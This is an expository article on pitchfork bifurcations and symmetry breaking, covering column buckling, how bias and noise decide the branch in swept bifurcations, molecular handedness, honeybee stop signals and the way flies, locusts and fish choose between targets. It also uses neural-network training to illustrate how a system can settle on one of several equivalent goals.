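# Pitchfork symmetry breaking and arbitrary selection among equivalent goals

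## What is a pitchfork bifurcation, and when does it offer a system equivalent goals?

A pitchfork bifurcation occurs when a system's single symmetric resting state becomes unstable and two new resting states appear, mirror images of each other. It is studied in bifurcation theory, the part of mathematics concerned with abrupt changes in a system's behavior as some condition varies smoothly. The name comes from the diagram of the resting states, in which a single line splits into three prongs. The two outer prongs are the new states, which are equally good by whatever standard produced them, and the system ends up in one of them. Pitchfork bifurcations occur in mechanics, in models of animals that must head for one of two targets, and in the training of neural networks, where an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) from a nearly symmetric arrangement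 to one of several solutions that score equally well.

### A column under load

*Introduction to Dynamical Systems* (Hunter, 2011) gives a mechanical example simple enough to solve. A hinge joins two rigid rods end to end, a spring in the hinge resists bending, and forces press on the two free ends. Hunter lays the rods flat, but they would form a crude column if they stood upright and their weight were ignored.

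The column's *state* at any moment is a single number, the angle x between the rods and the line of the load, which is positive if the hinge bulges to the right and negative if it bulges to the left. An *equilibrium* is a state in which the column stays if nothing disturbs it. It is *stable* if small disturbances die away and unstable if they grow. The straight column, x = 0, is an equilibrium under any load. Under a light load it is stable, because the spring pushes a displaced hinge back. Under a heavy load it is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, and any small displacement grows until the spring and the load balance again at a larger angle. They balance again because the spring's resistance rises in proportion to the angle, while the load's leverage rises more slowly, with the sine of the angle.

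Hunter combines the load λ, the rod length L and the spring's stiffness k into one number, µ = 2λL/k. The equilibria are the solutions of x = µ sin x. Up to µ = 1, the only equilibrium is the straight column. Just above µ = 1, two more appear, at about ±√(6(µ − 1)) radians. A load 1% over the critical value bends the column about 14 degrees to the left or right, and a load 5% over bends it about 31 degrees. This is a *bifurcation*, a change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria as a parameter, here the load, passes a critical value. According to Hunter, buckling was among the first bifurcation problems studied; Euler worked on the buckling of an elastic beam in 1757.

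### The normal form and its two wells

Close to the critical load the column obeys a simpler equation. Expand the sine in powers of x and keep the terms that matter for small angles. Assume also enough friction that the column creeps toward equilibrium and does not swing past it. After a change of units the result is

dx/dt = rx − x³

where r = µ − 1 is the amount by which the load exceeds its critical value. Mathematicians call this the *normal form* of the pitchfork, the simplest equation that other pitchforks resemble near the point of bifurcation. When r is positive, the term rx pushes the state away from the centre and the term −x³ pulls it back, weakly at first and then strongly enough to stop it.

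The same motion can be pictured with the potential V = −rx²/2 + x⁴/4. Since dx/dt = −dV/dx, the state slides down the curve V at a speed equal to its steepness. Equilibria are where the curve is flat, and the stable ones are at the bottoms of valleys. When r is negative, the curve has one valley, centred on zero. When r is positive, it has a hump at zero with a valley on each side.

Setting x(r − x²) = 0 gives an equilibrium at x = 0 for every r and, when r is positive, two more at x = ±√r. The derivative of the right-hand side, r − 3x², is the rate at which a small disturbance grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). It equals r at the centre and −2r at each outer equilibrium. The height of the curve is −r²/2 + r²/4 = −r²/4 at the outer equilibria and zero at the centre, so each well is r²/4 deep.

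| r | Equilibria | Growth rate of a small disturbance | Depth of each well |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 (stable) | one valley only |
| 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 (unstable) | |
| | ±0.5 | −0.5 (stable) | about 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 (unstable) | |
| | ±1 | −2 (stable) | 0.25 |

Between r = 0.25 and r = 1, the outer equilibria only double their distance from the centre, while the wells become sixteen times deeper. A modest push can therefore move the system from one side to the other soon after the bifurcation, but the same push is too weak later. The system also settles slowly at the bifurcation point itself. At r = −1, a state that starts at x = 1 falls to 0.1 in about 2 units of time. At r = 0, where only the cubic term pulls it in, the same fall takes about 50.

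(In the *subcritical* form, dx/dt = rx + x³, the outer pair is unstable and exists only for negative r, so a system whose centre loses stability finds no new resting place nearby and leaves for some distant state.)

An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from nearby and returns to after small disturbances. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points from which the system ends there. Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, within which all the surface water runs toward the same low point. For positive r, the normal form has two attractors, √r and −√r. The basin of √r is every positive x, the basin of −√r is every negative x, and zero is the border between them. No trajectory crosses that border, because only one solution passes through any given state, and the solution that passes through zero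 stays at zero. An undisturbed column that starts slightly to the right of straight therefore ends on the right.

### Why symmetry makes twins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) defines a symmetry as invariance under a specified group of transformations, and treats the things those transformations exchange with one another as a class of equivalents. For the column, the transformation is reflection, x → −x. If the rule is dx/dt = f(x), reflection leaves it unchanged when f(−x) = −f(x), that is, when f is an odd function.

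The distinctive features of the pitchfork follow from that condition, f(−x) = −f(x). Putting x = 0 gives f(0) = −f(0), so f(0) = 0 and the centre is always an equilibrium. It can lose its stability, but it cannot move or vanish. As long as the rule keeps its symmetry, off-centre equilibria come in pairs, because if f(a) = 0, then f(−a) = −f(a) = 0. The slope of an odd function is the same at a and −a, so both equilibria are stable or both are unstable, and if they are stable, small disturbances die away equally fast at each. The potential is also the same at both, so neither well is deeper.

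Rosales (2004), in *Bifurcations*, writes an odd f as x·g(x², r). Because g depends on x only through x², nonzero solutions of g = 0 come in pairs ±x. Near the bifurcation, g is generally approximately r ± x², and the minus sign gives the normal form above.

The pitchfork depends heavily on symmetry. In a system with no special structure, equilibria usually appear and disappear in pairs, one stable and one unstable, through a saddle-node bifurcation. Crawford (1991) calls this "the typical case" and ties the pitchfork to reflection symmetry. A pitchfork requires certain terms in the expansion of f to be exactly zero, including the constant term and the term in x². Rosales warns against assuming that anything in a real system is exactly zero unless something restricts how the system can be perturbed. Reflection symmetry is such a restriction. Where it holds only approximately, a small systematic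 push h toward one branch remains, and the pitchfork splits into one continuous branch and another that the system can reach only by a jump.

*Symmetry breaking* occurs when a system with a symmetric rule settles in a state that lacks the symmetry. The rule for the loaded column treats left and right alike, but the column buckles to one side. Earman's *Curie's Principle and spontaneous symmetry breaking* traces two ideas to an 1894 publication by the physicist Pierre Curie. The first is that any asymmetry in effects must be found in their causes, and the second is that phenomena generally do not show the symmetries of the laws that govern them. The normal form is consistent with both. A perfectly straight column that is never disturbed stays straight under any load, because x = 0 is a solution. Actual columns buckle because they are never quite straight, or because something jogs them. So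 the cause does contain an asymmetry, but it may be far too small to measure, and it is in the starting state or the disturbance, not in the rule.

### From attractors to goals

This mathematics lets us define a goal without appealing to minds. A *goal* is the set of outcomes that a system reliably steers toward from many starting points and returns to after disturbances. Observers can infer the goal of a trained agent (a program that selects actions, such as a robot's controller) by starting it in many different situations, interfering with it along the way, and seeing which outcomes it reaches. These outcomes are states of the agent together with its surroundings. If a robot delivers parcels, for example, the outcome that matters is the parcel's arrival, and the numbers inside the controller matter only as a means to that.

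This definition gives the buckled column a goal, which is odd in ordinary English. *Defining optimization* calls this problem "boring optimization": nearly every attempt to define optimization counts any system with an attractor, whereas people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. This isn't a serious problem for the definition, because steering comes in degrees, which can be measured by how many starting points lead to the target and how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb. The column recovers from a nudge to its angle but from little else. If a board is in its way, it leans on the board. A delivery robot that meets a locked door and takes another corridor can absorb many more kinds of disturbance, so the word "goal" fits it better. *Defining optimization* also raises the worry that one could call whatever a system ends up doing its target. Requiring many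 starting points and recovery from disturbances addresses this, since a single trajectory meets neither requirement.

It is harder to decide how finely to divide the outcomes. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, surveyed the existing definitions of "attractor", found no agreement on which was most useful, and proposed his own, based on where almost all starting points lead. Under his definition, any finite union of attractors is also an attractor, so the two wells of the pitchfork can count as two attractors or as a single two-member attractor whose basin is the whole line except zero. Milnor calls an attractor *minimal* when no smaller part of it is an attractor, and each well is minimal. Goals have the same ambiguity about how to count them, and it makes a practical difference.

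Suppose a warehouse has identical loading bays at its east and west ends, and a robot's training score counts only the parcels it delivers to either bay. Training could produce a robot that takes each parcel to the nearer bay, one that always goes east, or one that always goes west. All three deliver every parcel, so they get full marks. The robots have *equivalent goals*, meaning different goals that score the same, or almost the same, on the objective that selects between them.

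We can distinguish the two robots by moving them partway through a trip. Suppose each starts a little east of the middle and sets off, and we then move it near the west bay. The nearest-bay robot delivers to the west bay, because its goal includes both bays and we have moved it from one basin to the other. The always-east robot turns round and drives the length of the building to the east bay. That bay is its only goal, so the move was a disturbance from which it recovered.

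### Two places where a choice can occur

The warehouse contains two different forks, and the first is in behaviour. A robot that heads for the nearest bay faces a symmetric choice when it stands exactly midway between two bays, and some small disturbance sends it east this time and perhaps west the next. The evolving state is the robot's position, which changes over seconds or minutes, and the fork recurs with every parcel. The robot's goal stays the same whichever way it goes.

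The other fork happens during *training*, where the evolving state is the network's set of weights, which change through thousands or millions of small adjustments. The loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs and that training is meant to reduce, plays the part of V. One training run may end at weights that make the robot always go east, while another, identical except for its random starting weights, may end at weights that make it always go west. This fork happens once per run, before anyone uses the robot, and sets the direction of every later delivery, so someone who watched only the finished robot would not see it.

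A training problem with a single weight shows how closely the second kind can match the normal form. Suppose a computer searches for a number whose square is 2 by minimising (x² − 2)² with gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. With very small steps, the guess follows dx/dt = 4(2x − x³), which is the pitchfork equation at r = 2, running four times as fast. A guess of 1 leads to √2 ≈ 1.414, and a guess of −1 leads to −√2. A guess of exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero. In a network with many weights, the corresponding point is usually a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The objective is zero at both answers, so the starting guess determines which one is reached.

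The answer reached from a given starting point depends on the training method as well as the objective. If each step is 0.05 times the slope, descent from 3 overshoots to −1.2 on the first step and then converges to −1.414, although 3 lies well inside the positive basin of the smooth equation. This happens because discrete steps can jump across zero, which continuous trajectories cannot do.

The sign matters only if later calculations depend on it. If the next calculation squares the answer, the two solutions are interchangeable, but if it uses the answer as the length of a diagonal, the negative solution is wrong. Similarly, many symmetries of a neural network only relabel its weights. Swapping two hidden units (intermediate calculating elements), for example, does not change the function that the network computes, so breaking that symmetry produces different weights but the same behaviour.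 A pitchfork in training offers equivalent goals only when its branches correspond to systems that steer toward different outcomes and the objective does not distinguish between them.

For any trained system, we have to ask whether such a selection during training changed what the system pursues and, if so, what caused it. The cause could be a small, easily overlooked difference in score under the training objective, a systematic bias in the training method, or an accident such as the random initial weights.

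## What decides which branch a system takes?

When a loaded column buckles, the side it takes depends on three influences. The *offset*, x₀, is the small angle of the hinge when the straight position becomes unstable, and it acts only once, at the start. *Noise* is constant random jostling, from air currents or footsteps, that pushes both ways, so its pushes partly cancel. The *bias*, h, is a small push that always points the same way, as it would if the spring relaxed at a slightly bent angle, so its effect adds up. If we straightened the column and loaded it again, only the bias would be the same.

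With the bias included, the normal form becomes

dx/dt = h + rx − x³

Suppose h is positive, so that it favours the positive branch. A negative h gives the mirror image of everything below.

### How a bias takes the pitchfork apart

The equilibria are now the solutions of x³ − rx = h. For h = 0.01 they are:

| r | Continuous branch (stable) | Border (unstable) | Disconnected branch (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
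| −1 | 0.010 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.215 | none | none |
| 0.088 | 0.342 | −0.171 | −0.171 |
| 0.25 | 0.519 | −0.040 | −0.479 |
| 1 | 1.005 | −0.010 | −0.995 |

The equilibrium that began near the centre stays stable and moves smoothly upward to become the positive branch. The other two equilibria appear together when r passes 3(h/2)^(2/3), which is about 0.088 here. This is the saddle-node bifurcation of the previous section, also called a *fold*, and the whole diagram is an *imperfect pitchfork*. When the negative branch appears, the state is already half a unit away from it, on the other side of the border. Without noise, a system that passes slowly through this range therefore always takes the positive branch.

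Any nonzero h has this effect. A smaller h only brings the fold closer to r = 0 and narrows the gap. A tie requires h to be exactly zero, and Hanggi, Moss and McClintock (1986), in *Branch selectivity at a pitchfork bifurcation in the presence of noise*, hold that macroscopic systems such as lasers and reacting chemicals always have some bias and some noise. As *Non-equilibrium transitions in multiscale systems with a bifurcating slow manifold* (2017) points out, only one of the two pieces of the broken diagram contains a bifurcation point. If r falls again, a state on the negative branch reaches the fold and has to jump, whereas a state on the positive branch returns smoothly to the centre.

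A bias has the most effect near r = 0. At r = −1, a bias of 0.01 displaces the state by 0.01, but at r = 0 the same bias displaces the state by 0.215, because only the cubic term opposes the bias. At r = 0, a bias of one millionth displaces the state by 0.01, which is ten thousand times the bias.

In *The effect of noise on pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations*, Juel, Darbyshire and Mullin (1997) studied an electronic oscillator and a simulation of it that they could make perfectly symmetric. In the symmetric simulation, noise kept the system hopping between the two branches just above the critical point, and it settled only when the control parameter was about 1% above critical. They then added a constant imperfection of 0.0001, about a tenth of that in the real circuit, alongside noise with a typical size of 0.01. The simulation never moved to the disconnected branch by itself, but it stayed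 there if they started it there. They concluded that natural imperfections override the noise at a pitchfork. This holds for their noise level, but stronger noise or a quicker passage can reverse it, as the probabilities below show.

### Sudden onset

Suppose someone drops the full load on the column at once, so that r jumps from a negative value to a positive one and stays there. Close to the centre the cubic term is negligible, and the equation dx/dt = h + rx has the solution

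x(t) = (x₀ + h/r)e^(rt) − h/r

The exponential soon dominates, so the sign of x₀ + h/r determines the branch. The bias moves the border between the basins from zero to about −h/r, so the system takes the branch the bias favors unless the offset lies beyond that border.

If the offsets vary from run to run with a normal distribution centred on zero and a standard deviation of σ, the favoured branch wins with probability Φ(h/(rσ)). Here Φ(z) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For r = 1 and h = 0.01:

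| Spread of offsets, σ | h/(rσ) | Probability of the favoured branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.001 | 10 | practically 100% |

The bias is the same in all three rows, but an observer would need hundreds of runs to notice it in the top row, while in the bottom row the system's choice of branch would look predetermined.

Noise after the jump has a similar effect. If its intensity is ε, the random kicks alone would spread the state with variance εt over a time t. Later kicks have less time to grow, so together the kicks act like an extra random offset with variance ε/(2r). The probability becomes Φ((h/r)/√(σ² + ε/(2r))), which is about 56% for r = 1, h = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and no other offset (σ = 0).

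The size of the jump also matters, because a larger r carries the state away faster and leaves the bias a time of only about 1/r to act. At r = 4, the 54% in the table falls to 51%.

### Slow onset

Now let the load grow gradually, so that r = γt, where γ is the speed of the sweep. The sweep begins at negative t, with the symmetric state still stable, and r crosses zero at t = 0. Near the centre,

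dx/dt = h + γt·x + noise

The displacement from a push at time s shrinks while r is negative and grows while r is positive. By a later time t it has changed by the factor e^(γ(t² − s²)/2). This factor is the product of e^(γt²/2), which is the same for every displacement and so cannot change the sign of their sum, and e^(−γs²/2), which is the weight of the push. The branch therefore depends on the sign of the weighted sum of all the pushes, and the weights are large only within about 1/√γ before or after the crossing.

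The bias contributes h times the total weight, which is h√(2π/γ). The noise contributes a normal variable with mean zero and variance ε√(π/γ), the integral of the squared weights times ε. Dividing the bias's contribution by the standard deviation of the noise's gives

N = h√(2/ε)·(π/γ)^(1/4)

and the favoured branch wins with probability Φ(N).

The starting offset has a negligible effect on which branch the system takes. In a sweep that begins at r = −1 with γ = 0.01, its weight is e^(−50), about 10⁻²². *Stochastic calculus*, an analysis of slowly swept bifurcations, reaches the same conclusion for noise that is not extraordinarily weak relative to the speed of the sweep.

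Bias and noise appear in N only through h/√ε. The following values hold when that ratio is 0.1, for example for h = 0.01 with ε = 0.01, or for h = 0.00001 with ε = 10⁻⁸:

| Sweep speed, γ | Time near the centre, 1/√γ | N | Φ(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.60 | 72% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1.88 | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5.95 | practically 100% |

A slower sweep increases the influence of the bias relative to noise, because the effect of steady pushes grows in proportion to time, while that of random ones grows only with its square root. But N grows only as the fourth root of 1/γ, so doubling it takes a sweep sixteen times slower, and making up for a bias ten times weaker takes one ten thousand times slower. *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions* (2018), which applies the theory to decisions made by cells, gives a geometric description in which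 the state, during a slow sweep, has already moved away from the unstable border by the time the border appears.

The derivation ignores the cubic term, which is safe only if the noise cannot carry the state far from the centre while the weights are still large. Berglund and Gentz (2000), in *Pathwise description of dynamic pitchfork bifurcations with additive noise*, proved that the paths at first stay within about √ε/γ^(1/4) of the centre, in the notation used here, and probably leave its neighbourhood soon after r reaches √γ. The cubic term is small at that distance only if ε is well below γ. The pair h = 0.00001, ε = 10⁻⁸ satisfies this condition in every row of the table. The pair h = 0.01, ε = 0.01 is borderline in the top row, so its 72% there is approximate, and it fails the condition badly in the bottom row.

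In that regime, as *Stochastic calculus* describes, a path crosses between the branches many times before it settles. The odds then follow the difference in depth between the two wells, which is about 2h√r, until the wells become too deep for the noise to cross. For h = ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.000001, a standard estimate of the crossing rate puts this point at r ≈ 0.4, where the odds are about 14 to 1. The favoured branch wins about 93% of the time, not practically always. (How hard it is to undo a choice after that point is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

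### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

The formula for N came out of a puzzle in chemistry. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, called *enantiomers*. Ordinary reactions make both in almost equal amounts, yet living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed (L) amino acids. In 1953 F. C. Frank proposed a mechanism that could produce this imbalance, in which each form catalyses its own production and the two forms destroy each other when they meet.

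Kondepudi and Prigogine (2015), in *Dissipative Structures*, a chapter of their thermodynamics textbook, work through a version in which two ingredients, S and T, combine into either a left-handed or a right-handed molecule, and one molecule of each kind can join into an inactive product that leaves the system. This removal does not change the difference between the two amounts, but it keeps the total low. A high total would suppress the difference, because the self-catalysing reactions also run in reverse. When the supply of S and T is large enough, any small difference grows. With the chapter's rate constants and both ingredients at concentration 1, the mixture settles at concentrations of about 1.17 for one form and 0.33 for the other. The equations are symmetric, so they do not determine which form ends up ahead.

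The weak nuclear force biases the choice between L-amino acids and their mirror images. Unlike the other forces, it distinguishes left from right, and calculations give the L forms a slightly lower energy. Kondepudi and Prigogine put the resulting difference in production rates at about one part in 10¹⁷. *Weak neutral currents and the origin of biomolecular chirality* (Kondepudi and Nelson, 1985) argued that this difference could determine the outcome over about 15,000 years if the chemical system passed slowly enough through its critical point, although most people who had considered the difference thought it far too small to matter. Kondepudi's *Selection of Molecular Chirality by Extremely Weak Chiral Interactions* puts the probability at about 98%, which corresponds to N ≈ 2, and adds that the mechanism does not depend on the details of the reactions.

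The derivation starts from symmetry and holds whatever the reactions are. Close to the critical point, the difference α between the two forms obeys an equation with a cubic term, a term proportional to α whose coefficient changes sign, a constant bias and noise. This is the section's equation with different constants. A tiny h can decide the branch for two reasons. Concentrations that rise slowly, for instance in an ancient ocean, make γ very small, and the noise comes from individual molecular events, which average out in a large volume. Hegstrom and Kondepudi later imagined a pool of 10 square kilometres, several metres deep, with reactants flowing in for 50,000 to 100,000 years.

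### The test in a circuit

Nobody can rerun the origin of life, but an electronic circuit that obeys the same equation can be run through the branching point thousands of times. Moss, Kondepudi and McClintock (1985), in *Branch selectivity at the bifurcation of a bistable system with external noise*, reported measurements of this kind, and Kondepudi, Moss and McClintock (1986), in *Observation of symmetry breaking, state selection and sensitivity*, gave a fuller account. In their circuit, one voltage represented x and a control voltage represented r. A switch held x at zero before each run. A generator then swept the control voltage upward through its critical value, while the experimenters added noise and a small constant voltage as the bias. The two branches were never exactly balanced, because imperfections in the components left an unwanted bias of about 0.003 volts, roughly a fifth of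 the 0.016 volts that the experimenters added on purpose.

In one comparison they released the circuit at x = 0 with the control already above its critical value, and the favoured branch won by 1.7 to 1. With the same noise and the same strength of bias, but with the control sweeping from −1 volt to +1 volt at 32 volts per second, the odds over 5,000 runs were 21.6 to 1. As percentages, the favoured branch went from 63% to 96%. They then varied the speed of the sweep at a fixed bias and noise level:

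| Time per volt of sweep (seconds) | Measured odds for the favoured branch | Odds from the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 5.5 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 0.046 | 6.5 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 0.092 | 8.2 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 0.174 | 9.1 to 1 | 12.9 to 1 |
| 0.348 | 13.5 to 1 | – |
| 0.700 | 18.6 to 1 | – |

The odds of taking the biased branch rose as the sweep slowed, and for the faster sweeps the theory came close to the measured odds. The last two rows have no theoretical value because the approximation does not cover sweeps that slow. Extending the fourth-root law to the bottom row gives odds of about 50 to 1, well above the circuit's 18.6 to 1. The measured odds fall below the law where the cubic term should begin to matter, which is some reassurance that the derivation fails as expected.

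In real noise, unlike idealised noise, each push tends to resemble the one just before it. *Branch selection in the presence of coloured noise* (1986) varied how long this resemblance lasted in an electronic system and found that the duration had little effect on which branch the system took.

### The dispute over handedness

The circuit confirms the equation, but chemists disagree about whether early chemistry followed it, passing through the critical point slowly enough and with little enough noise. Kondepudi and Prigogine write that there is no consensus on whether L-amino acids came to dominate by chance or because of the weak force. They also concede that no experiment shows how molecules with the required self-catalysis could have arisen before life. *Entropic Analysis of Mirror Symmetry Breaking in Chiral Hypercycles*, by contrast, describes a consensus that handedness most likely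 arose through spontaneous symmetry breaking, which it defines as happening without any external chiral influence.

Other models can produce one-handedness without the bias, though this doesn't show that the bias was absent. Piñeros and Tlusty (2022), in *Spontaneous chiral symmetry breaking in a random driven chemical system*, simulated randomly generated reaction networks and found that one-handed states could emerge from fluctuations when the network drew energy from its surroundings. In the model of Jafarpour, Biancalani and Goldenfeld (2017), the randomness of self-replication is enough to drive the mixture to one form, without the bias or mutual destruction.

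The most useful question is how strong the bias must be to determine the outcome for a given amount of noise. In *Chiral selectivity vs. noise in spontaneous mirror symmetry breaking*, Hochberg, Buhse and colleagues (2023) simulate reactions with a fluctuating temperature to look for the threshold at which a tiny energy difference begins to determine the outcome. Their approach treats chance and bias as two ends of one scale, as the formulas do. No formula can settle which of the two decided the outcome on Earth, because there is only one outcome to go on. A single left-handed result favours a 98% bias over a coin toss by less than two to one.

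### When chance decides

The branch depends on the same two quantities after a sudden jump and in a slow sweep. The first is the accumulated bias, which is the bias multiplied by the time the system spends near the symmetric state, about 1/r after a jump and about 2.5/√γ in a sweep. The second is the random displacement over the same period, which comes from what remains of the starting offset and from accumulated noise. If the accumulated bias is much smaller than the random displacement, chance determines the branch, and repeated runs split almost evenly. If it is several times larger, nearly every run ends on the same branch, even though the bias may be far too weak to notice anywhere else.

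## How do animals and swarms choose between two equally good targets?

The branches of the pitchfork are angles in the buckling column and voltages in the circuit. For a honeybee swarm looking for a home, or a fly walking toward two identical posts, the branches are destinations, which we would ordinarily call goals. Biologists have modelled both choices with equations that contain a pitchfork and have tested parts of the models on live animals.

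### Stop signals in a honeybee swarm

In spring several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days, while several hundred scouts search for a cavity to live in. A scout that finds a good one returns and performs a *waggle dance*, which tells other scouts where it is. Some of them visit the site and dance for it in turn, so a site with more dancers gains new ones faster. This process is called *recruitment*. Scouts also lose interest in a site and stop dancing for it, which is called *abandonment*. The swarm has chosen a site when the number of scouts for it reaches a threshold, or *quorum*.

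A swarm whose scouts are committed equally to two sites may never take off, or may struggle to stay together in flight. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied a behaviour that could prevent such ties, the *stop signal*, in which one bee butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. The researchers filmed 40 dancers in two swarms. Of these, 23 received 109 signals in total, and they stopped dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began. The effect is cumulative, and a single signal seldom ends a dance, as *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* also notes.

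The researchers then took two more swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest cavities and offered each a pair of identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts for the other box and only 24 from scouts for their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, this difference disappeared (185 against 210). In two control swarms with only one box, 26% of the dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

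These counts show that scouts direct their signals at the dancers for rival sites. Seeley and colleagues concluded from a model, not from these counts, that the signals break ties. Two swarms are also too few to show how often a swarm would choose each of two equal boxes.

### How cross-inhibition ends a deadlock

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed that model in detail. Let a and b be the fractions of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let u = 1 − a − b be the uncommitted fraction. For two equal sites, and without noise,

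da/dt = γu + ρua − αa − σab

db/dt = γu + ρub − αb − σab

Here γ is the rate at which scouts discover a site on their own, ρ the recruitment rate and α the abandonment rate. The last term is *cross-inhibition*, in which scouts for one site meet scouts for the other and, at a rate σ, make them uncommitted again. Pais and colleagues set γ and ρ equal to the site's quality, v, and α equal to 1/v, so bees take up good sites quickly and give them up slowly. σ does not depend on quality.

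Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the lead of site A, D = a − b:

dD/dt = (vu − 1/v)D

The bracket plays the part of r in the normal form. A small lead grows if vu is greater than 1/v, that is, if more than 1/v² of the scouts are uncommitted. Cross-inhibition has dropped out, because it removes equally many scouts from both sides, much as the pairing of left-handed and right-handed molecules left their difference unchanged. Its effect is indirect. It keeps scouts in the uncommitted pool, where the larger group can recruit them faster than it loses members. Setting u to 1/v² at the tie gives the critical strength

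σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

Below σ* the tie is stable, and above it there are two attractors, one for each site. The table shows where the solutions settle when σ is 4.

| Site quality, v | Critical strength, σ* | Scouts for the two sites at σ = 4 | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.64 | 33% and 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 3.56 | 50% and 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.14 | 87% and 7% | 6% |

If v is 1 or less, no amount of cross-inhibition breaks the tie, since the uncommitted fraction cannot exceed 1.

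So the same swarm, signalling at the same rate, stays deadlocked between two poor sites and commits to one of two good ones. Pais and colleagues argue that this is useful. A deadlocked swarm still has scouts free to search, and in their simulation it eventually adopted a better third site that the scouts discovered late. If no better site turns up and the bees' energy reserves are running down, the swarm could signal more and more until σ passes σ* and it settles for one of the poor sites. (One sentence in the paper's introduction has the relation backwards, with stronger cross-inhibition raising the quality needed to break a tie. The formula and the table above give the opposite.)

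Breaking the tie depends on scouts sending stop signals to dancers for the rival site. If scouts stopped dancers for their own site just as readily, the larger group would lose more bees to stop signals, a further term −σ(a + b) would enter the bracket, and the tie would be stable at any σ. Seeley and colleagues reached the same result for indiscriminate signalling. They also found a stable deadlock in an older model in which scouts convert rivals directly to their own site.

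When one site is slightly better, the difference acts as a bias and unfolds the pitchfork, as the previous section described. If the difference is small and σ is high, the worse site still has an attractor, and the swarm can end up there. The difference needed to remove that attractor grows roughly in proportion to the average quality of the sites and is larger when σ is larger. The strong signalling that breaks ties therefore also makes the swarm treat more pairs of unequal sites as if they were equal.

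The targeting of the signals is well supported in bees, but nobody in these studies measured σ* in a swarm or watched one stay deadlocked over two poor sites. Pais and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which swarms chose one good site over four mediocre ones. They think the swarms must have been deadlocked over the mediocre sites until their scouts found the good one, but they inferred this from the outcome.

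The equations' form is also open to question. The term σab makes inhibition proportional to the number of rivals, whereas *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) models inhibition that begins only when stop signals reach a minimum level. The equations also assume a very large swarm in which any scout may meet any other. Gray, Franci and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) and proved that a pitchfork occurs in any fixed network where each member can influence every other, directly or through others. But they designed their equations to have a pitchfork, so the proof applies more to engineered groups than to bees.

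The choice can also depend on the size of the system. Zabzina, Dussutour and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making*, modelled slime moulds feeding at two sites. In their model, a small system uses both sites equally, a larger one concentrates on a single site, and a very large one uses both again. They report that this pattern is consistent with the behaviour of three strains of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*.

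### Flies, locusts and fish on the move

Unlike a swarm, which stays in one place while it decides, most animals decide as they travel. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* (Sridhar, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model of the brain in which each target excites its own group of neurons. The animal heads in the average of the directions that the active neurons represent. Groups excite one another when they represent similar directions and inhibit one another when the directions are very different. For two targets separated by an angle θ, as the animal sees them, the strength of the interaction is cos(π(θ/π)^ν), where ν is a tuning parameter. The interaction changes from excitation to inhibition at 90° when ν = 1 and at 45° when ν = 0.5.

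The angle between the targets therefore plays the same role as the load on the column. From far away, the two targets lie in nearly the same direction, both groups are active, and the animal heads midway between them. As it approaches, the angle widens until the two groups can no longer stay active together, and only one remains active. For some settings of the model, there is a range of angles at which heading midway and heading for one target are both stable, so the change is more abrupt than in the normal form.

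To test this, the researchers put animals in virtual reality. Flies and locusts saw identical black pillars in a white world, and young zebrafish saw virtual fish swimming side by side.

| Animal | Tested with two targets | Tested with three targets | Where averaging ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 30 | 30 | about 110° |
| Desert locust | 57 | 99 | about 90° |
| Zebrafish | 198 | 39, and 50 with uneven spacing | at a critical sideways distance between the virtual fish |

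The analysis used 122 of the 156 locusts tested. If two pillars were a metre apart, a fly coming up the middle would turn towards one of them about 35 cm from the line joining them, and a locust would turn at about 50 cm. The angle between the pillars at those distances is far larger than the smallest angle the animals can resolve, roughly 8° for flies and 2° for locusts. An inability to tell the pillars apart therefore does not explain why they averaged the two directions.

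With three pillars, the insects first dropped one of the outer pillars and later chose between the remaining two. About 30% of the flies and locusts instead went straight to a pillar. In the model such animals have a low ν, but Sridhar and colleagues suggest that some may also be left-handed or right-handed. They cite an experiment in which about a quarter of fruit flies strongly favoured one side in a Y-shaped maze.

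The competition between groups of neurons is inferred from a model that reproduces the measured trajectories, and other mechanisms could produce similar paths. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish* presents a model in which a fish's visual attention switches back and forth between its neighbours, and this reproduces key features of the zebrafish results. Sridhar and colleagues looked for such switching in the insects and found none. The insects headed for the midpoint until they turned.

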